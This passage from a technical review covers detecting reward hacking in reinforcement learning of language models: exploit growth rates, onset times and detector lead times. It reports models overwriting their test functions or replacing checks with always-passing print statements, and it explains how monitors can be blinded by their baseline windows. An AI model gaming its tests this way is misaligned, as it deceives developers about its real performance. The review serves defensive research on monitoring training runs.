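Write λ for 1/β, the strength of the reweighting that turns the reference policy into the ideal policy under a KL penalty. For two normal groups of equal spread, the reweighting multiplies the ratio of exploits to ordinary outputs by exp(λδ):

ε_λ / (1 − ε_λ) = exp(λδ) · ε / (1 − ε)

Suppose one in a million of the reference policy's outputs is an exploit, with a separation of 6. A sample of 10,000 reference outputs has a 1% chance of containing one, so a developer would probably start the run without seeing one. The table shows how the share of exploits grows. Its values of λ are in inverse standard deviations of ordinary scores.

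| Strength λ | Exploit share | Exploit outputs in 512 | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | 0.2 | |
| 1.5 | 0.8% | 4 | |
| 1.54 | 1% | 5 | count of high scores has even odds of firing |
| 1.84 | 5.9% | 30 | variance reaches 3 times its baseline |
| 2 | 14% | 72 | |
| 2.3 | 50% | 256 | |

The count here uses the stricter rule of six scores above the 99.9th percentile, which keeps false alarms rare over a whole run. Its cut-off rises with the ordinary scores. The average score is little help because, at a strength of 1.54, ordinary scores have risen by 1.54 standard deviations and the exploit adds only 0.06 to the average.

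Suppose the strength λ grows by 0.01 per step. The first exploit output then probably appears around step 73. The count can fire at every step, so it has probably fired by step 144, when exploits are still only 0.6% of outputs. The variance reaches its warning level around step 184, and exploits make up half of the outputs by step 230. If evaluations show a loss of quality once a tenth of outputs are exploits, at about step 194, the count gives about 50 steps of warning and the variance about 10.

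A larger separation makes an exploit easier to detect but also makes it spread faster. At this rate of training, the exploit's share grows from 1% to 50% in 77 steps at δ = 6 and in 115 steps at δ = 4.

The formula also assumes that training can reinforce outputs that the policy never samples. With 512 outputs per step, a one-in-a-million exploit would appear about once in 1,950 steps if its share stayed constant. Before it first appears, its share can grow only if it has something in common with outputs that training reinforces. Otherwise it stays rare until the policy happens to sample enough examples. This would fit the control runs by Lyu and colleagues, in which exploits that began at about 0.01% did not spread within 300 steps.

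### Onset times in controlled runs

Experiments with planted loopholes show how long these stages can last. In one coding environment, Qwen3-4B could overwrite the function that tested its solutions. It did this or tried to in 0.09% of outputs before training, and it learned the exploit within 80 to 100 training steps. If exploits made up half of the outputs by then and their odds grew at a constant rate, the odds doubled every 8 to 10 steps. The share of outputs with exploits would then have taken 50 to 65 steps to rise from 1% to 50%.

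That is less than an hour of training, because each 200-step run took about three hours. Someone who reads alerts the next morning would miss the window, so an alarm that pauses the run or saves a checkpoint is more useful than one that only sends an email.

When an exploit grows this fast, a long baseline period can also disable a monitor. For example, rlwatch computes its baseline over steps 51 to 70. On the growth path above, the average exploit share over those steps would be at least 6%, more than the 4.4% that disables rlwatch's variance warning at a separation of 4. Because the rewards in this experiment were mostly pass/fail, its timing is useful for designing a monitor of continuous scores, but its score distribution isn't.

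Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found an exploit that appeared even earlier and developed less regularly. They gave two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, write access to the tests for programming problems. From the first step, the models rewrote the tests in many outputs, but most of these attempts failed because the models' own solutions couldn't pass the rewritten tests. Between steps 10 and 25, the models mostly went back to trying to solve the problems. From about step 25, they rewrote the tests again, this time replacing the checks with print statements that always passed. The pattern appeared with all five random seeds for both models.

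A test on scores could not have distinguished the exploit in the first phase, because failed exploits earned low rewards. A monitor that looked for rewritten tests could have given about 25 steps' warning, but it would sometimes have been wrong. For example, when Wu and Tang used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them legitimately and never returned to the exploit. When they limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, both models returned to the exploit sooner.

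Onset can come much later with a language-model judge. In CHERRL, Wang and colleagues trained on eight combinations of data set and planted bias. Six produced an exploit, with onsets from step 68 to step 478. In five of the six, use of the exploit rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset. Exploits started later when the outputs that used them early in training were less likely to do the task well.

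The onset step depends on how onset is defined. Wang and colleagues required the gap between the biased and clean rewards and the exploit's share of high-scoring outputs to each pass a threshold, and they tried 12 pairs of thresholds. In one run, all the onsets fell between steps 91 and 95. In the run with the rigid output format, they ranged from step 301 to step 443, so the choice of thresholds could change any detector's measured delay on that run by up to 142 steps. A good test could detect the exploit before the defined onset, because the exploit must already be fairly common to meet the definition.

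*SimHack* uses a later milestone, the first training step at which at least half of the outputs are exploits. This step varied between repeated runs of the same training recipe, and models that used exploits more often before training sometimes reached it later. A developer therefore can't tell from the exploit rate before training how closely to watch a run.

*SimHack* uses a simulator to predict, before training starts, when a run will reach the milestone. For each prompt, the simulator tracks the probability of a correct answer, an exploit or another failure, and uses earlier runs to estimate how these change. After being fitted to 10 runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the median date for eight new recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model, with an average error of 11.3%. Predictions from five real runs of the same recipe had an error of 23.5%, partly because a median of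 five runs is noisy. *SimHack* also used the simulator to choose an order of training problems that postponed the milestone by 96.6%. These forecasts require an existing detector for the exploit and earlier runs on the same pool of prompts, so they can't warn of an unknown exploit.

### Measured delays outside language models

Published detection delays come mostly from other kinds of reinforcement learning. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, collected 15,247 episodes from Atari games, simulated robots, grid worlds and three environments of their own. Three experts labelled 2,156 of the episodes and classed 21.3% of those as reward hacking.

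One of the detectors they tried, an isolation forest, resembles the tests in the earlier sections. It splits the data at random and flags the points that become separated after only a few splits. Its ten inputs included the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of an episode's rewards, and the number of sudden jumps. The detector found 65% of the hacking episodes, and 70% of its flags were correct, for an F1 score of 0.67.

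An ensemble of six detectors reached an F1 score of 0.80, but two of them compare the reward with the true objective. A monitor that has only the grader's scores can't run those two, and a developer who could measure the true objective at every step would hardly need a statistical test. Removing either of these two detectors reduced the F1 score to about 0.76, a larger drop than removing any of the other four. Shihab and colleagues don't report a result with both removed, so the 0.67 is a better guide to what reward statistics can achieve.

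Even that result would be much less useful early in a run. The isolation forest's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 7% of honest episodes. If only 1% of episodes involved hacking, about one flag in twelve would be correct.

The full ensemble's average delays were 12.3, 8.7 and 15.2 episodes in the paper's three studies. In about a quarter of cases, hacking developed within 10 to 20 episodes, so a delay of 12 would last for most of the transition. The same delay would matter little in the two thirds of cases where hacking developed over more than 200 episodes. An episode is a single attempt at a task, so these figures don't translate into training steps, each of which has 512 outputs in the running example.

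It is also unclear how the researchers measured the delays. If they ran every combination of 15 environments, five algorithms and 10 seeds, they did 750 runs and recorded about 20 episodes per run. But the paper reports that hacking mainly began between episodes 200 and 800. The recorded episodes must then be a sample from longer runs, so a delay of 12 could mean 12 sampled episodes or 12 consecutive ones.

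### Perturbation tests and a lead of three checkpoints

The same researchers report a lead time for language models in a later paper. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, rewrite each output in two ways and score it again. One set of rewrites changes the format but keeps the content, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers. The other changes the content but keeps the format. If Δ_format and Δ_content are the average losses in score, the test flags outputs with a high value of

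G = Δ_format / (Δ_format + Δ_content)

In one of the paper's examples, an honest summary lost 0.08 points when its format changed and 0.15 when its content changed, so its G is about 0.35. An output that exploited formatting lost 0.31 points when its format changed and gained 0.12 when its content changed, so its G is 1.6, although the paper describes G as lying between 0 and 1.

The experiments covered four tasks, two model sizes, two training methods and two judges, with 10 checkpoints per run. The median lead time was 3 checkpoints, with the middle half between 2 and 4, and the false-positive rate was 6.2%. Lead time was measured up to the point when human raters preferred the trained model's outputs less than half the time. This end point favors the tests, because the win rate can fall far from its peak before it drops below 50%.

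The lead time may not come from the perturbation test. The paper gives dates for two alarms, at checkpoints 3 and 4, and both came from a detector that tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings, which requires new human ratings during training. The dates also conflict with the monitoring protocol in the paper's appendix, which reserves the first five checkpoints for calibration and allows no alarms during them.

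The figures for ordinary reinforcement learning have a more serious problem: the two papers attribute the same results to different methods. Both report 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall on 2,156 labelled episodes, but the 2025 paper credits the six-detector ensemble, while the main text of the 2026 paper credits perturbation tests. The appendices of the 2026 paper still describe the six detectors, and the results for each category of hacking are the same in both papers. Two different methods are very unlikely to match that closely, so the figures are at most evidence about the older ensemble and shouldn't count as a second, independent success for perturbation tests.

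The language-model results don't appear in the 2025 paper, so this duplication doesn't directly undermine the three-checkpoint lead. But given the conflict over calibration, that lead needs replication before a developer relies on it. The test also detects a narrow range of exploits. Akter and colleagues found that perturbations alone caught only 12–18% of confident hallucinations, flattery and invented citations.

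### Estimating the probability of exploits before they appear

A test on scores can detect an exploit only if the sample includes outputs that use it. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to measure a model's tendency to exploit a task while such outputs were still too rare to sample. The researchers trained a copy of the model on exploit solutions that contained no reasoning, then had the copy write reasoning for the same problems. They gave the opening words of that reasoning to the original model and let it finish.

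These openings make exploits more common, but the original model was unlikely to write them. To correct for this, the researchers weighted each successful exploit by the original model's probability of writing the opening divided by the copy's. The Wordle study used the same kind of importance weight.

If the copy writes an opening once in 100 attempts and the original model would write it once in a million, an exploit that follows counts as 0.0001 of an exploit. This method, called importance sampling, gives the right answer on average, but a single estimate can be far too low when the copy rarely writes the openings that matter most.

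The early estimates were far too low. At the first checkpoint, direct sampling found exploits in about 3 of every 10,000 outputs, while importance sampling gave an estimate of 3 in a billion. Some later estimates were above 100%. The early estimates were wrong partly because most early exploits looked accidental. The researchers examined 56 exploits from one early checkpoint, and in 62.5% of them the reasoning had no words about cheating or bypassing tests. Openings about how to cheat therefore did not match the reasoning that usually led to an exploit.

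The trend was more useful than the level, and the researchers used it to predict which types of exploit would eventually exceed 10% of outputs. They compared pairs containing one type that later passed 10% and one that didn't. The slope over the first two checkpoints ranked 90% of these pairs correctly, and adding the third checkpoint raised this to 100%. Direct sampling already put the overall exploit rate at about 0.3% by the second checkpoint, so the method wasn't always ahead of a simple count. But four types didn't appear in direct samples until much later, so a score test couldn't have detected them before then.

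EleutherAI's researchers consider the prediction task too easy. Most of the negative cases came from models trained on unrelated data, so the method mainly had to recognise which model was learning exploits. That model also learned by imitating examples of exploits in supervised training, rather than through reinforcement learning. A developer would also need examples of each exploit to train the copy.

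### Signals from reasoning and behaviour

TRACE, introduced in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), detects exploits by how little reasoning they need. It cuts a model's reasoning off at several points, forces an answer at each one, and measures the average reward. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward against the fraction of reasoning kept. A model that copies a leaked answer can earn the reward almost at once, so its curve rises early and the area is large. The alarm threshold is the average score of the policy before training.

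In a mathematics experiment with the answer disguised as a problem number, the method's score rose sharply once the model started to use the leak. The score stayed flat for a model trained without the leak, while reasoning length and KL divergence changed similarly for both models. This is evidence that the method detects an exploit as it grows, but the score gave no warning beforehand. Most of the evaluation also starts late. On the mathematics task, Wang, Joshi and colleagues began measuring detection over training only after the exploiting model had earned more reward than the honest one. The method works with pass/fail rewards, where tests for a high-scoring cluster fail, but its score could also rise when a model honestly learns to solve problems with less reasoning.

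Simple counts of behaviour can change before the reward does. In the book on failed training runs, Verma describes a search agent whose number of turns per task spiked about 15 steps before its reward fell. The book recommends saving a checkpoint and intervening when turns exceed 1.5 times their baseline, which it calls a rule of thumb. This failure was a training collapse rather than an exploit. During an exploit, the reward keeps rising and the number of turns may not change.

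The direction of the change is also unreliable. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a collapsed run in which a coding agent's average number of turns fell from 18.9 in the first five steps to 0.96 in the last five, while its training reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050. An alarm triggered only by a rise would have missed this collapse.

Wang's rule has the best measured lead time. It uses entropy, prediction accuracy and episode length to monitor agents trained with a prediction bonus. It gave warnings 13 to 73 steps before three collapses that were not used to design it, and at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs. These agents did exploit the bonus. But detecting three out of three is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and near-perfect prediction is a warning sign only for this exploit.

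### The missing measurements for score tests

No published study appears to have measured the detection delay or lead time of a dip test, mixture fit, tail statistic or within-prompt spread test on reward model scores. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* comes close by reporting a sharp rise in its Mahalanobis outlier measure, but that measure uses the reward model's internal representation, not its scores. The lead times of 50 steps for the count alarm and 10 steps for the variance alarm are therefore calculated for one assumed rate of growth.

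CHERRL could supply real values, because its clean reward shows when quality starts to fall. The two runs without an exploit could provide a check for false alarms, but two runs are too few to estimate a low false-alarm rate. Each test would need a threshold fixed in advance, and all the tests would need the same false-alarm rate. Each test's delay should be reported for both the earliest and latest onset dates, because in the format run, switching between them changes the delay by more than the count's entire calculated lead time.
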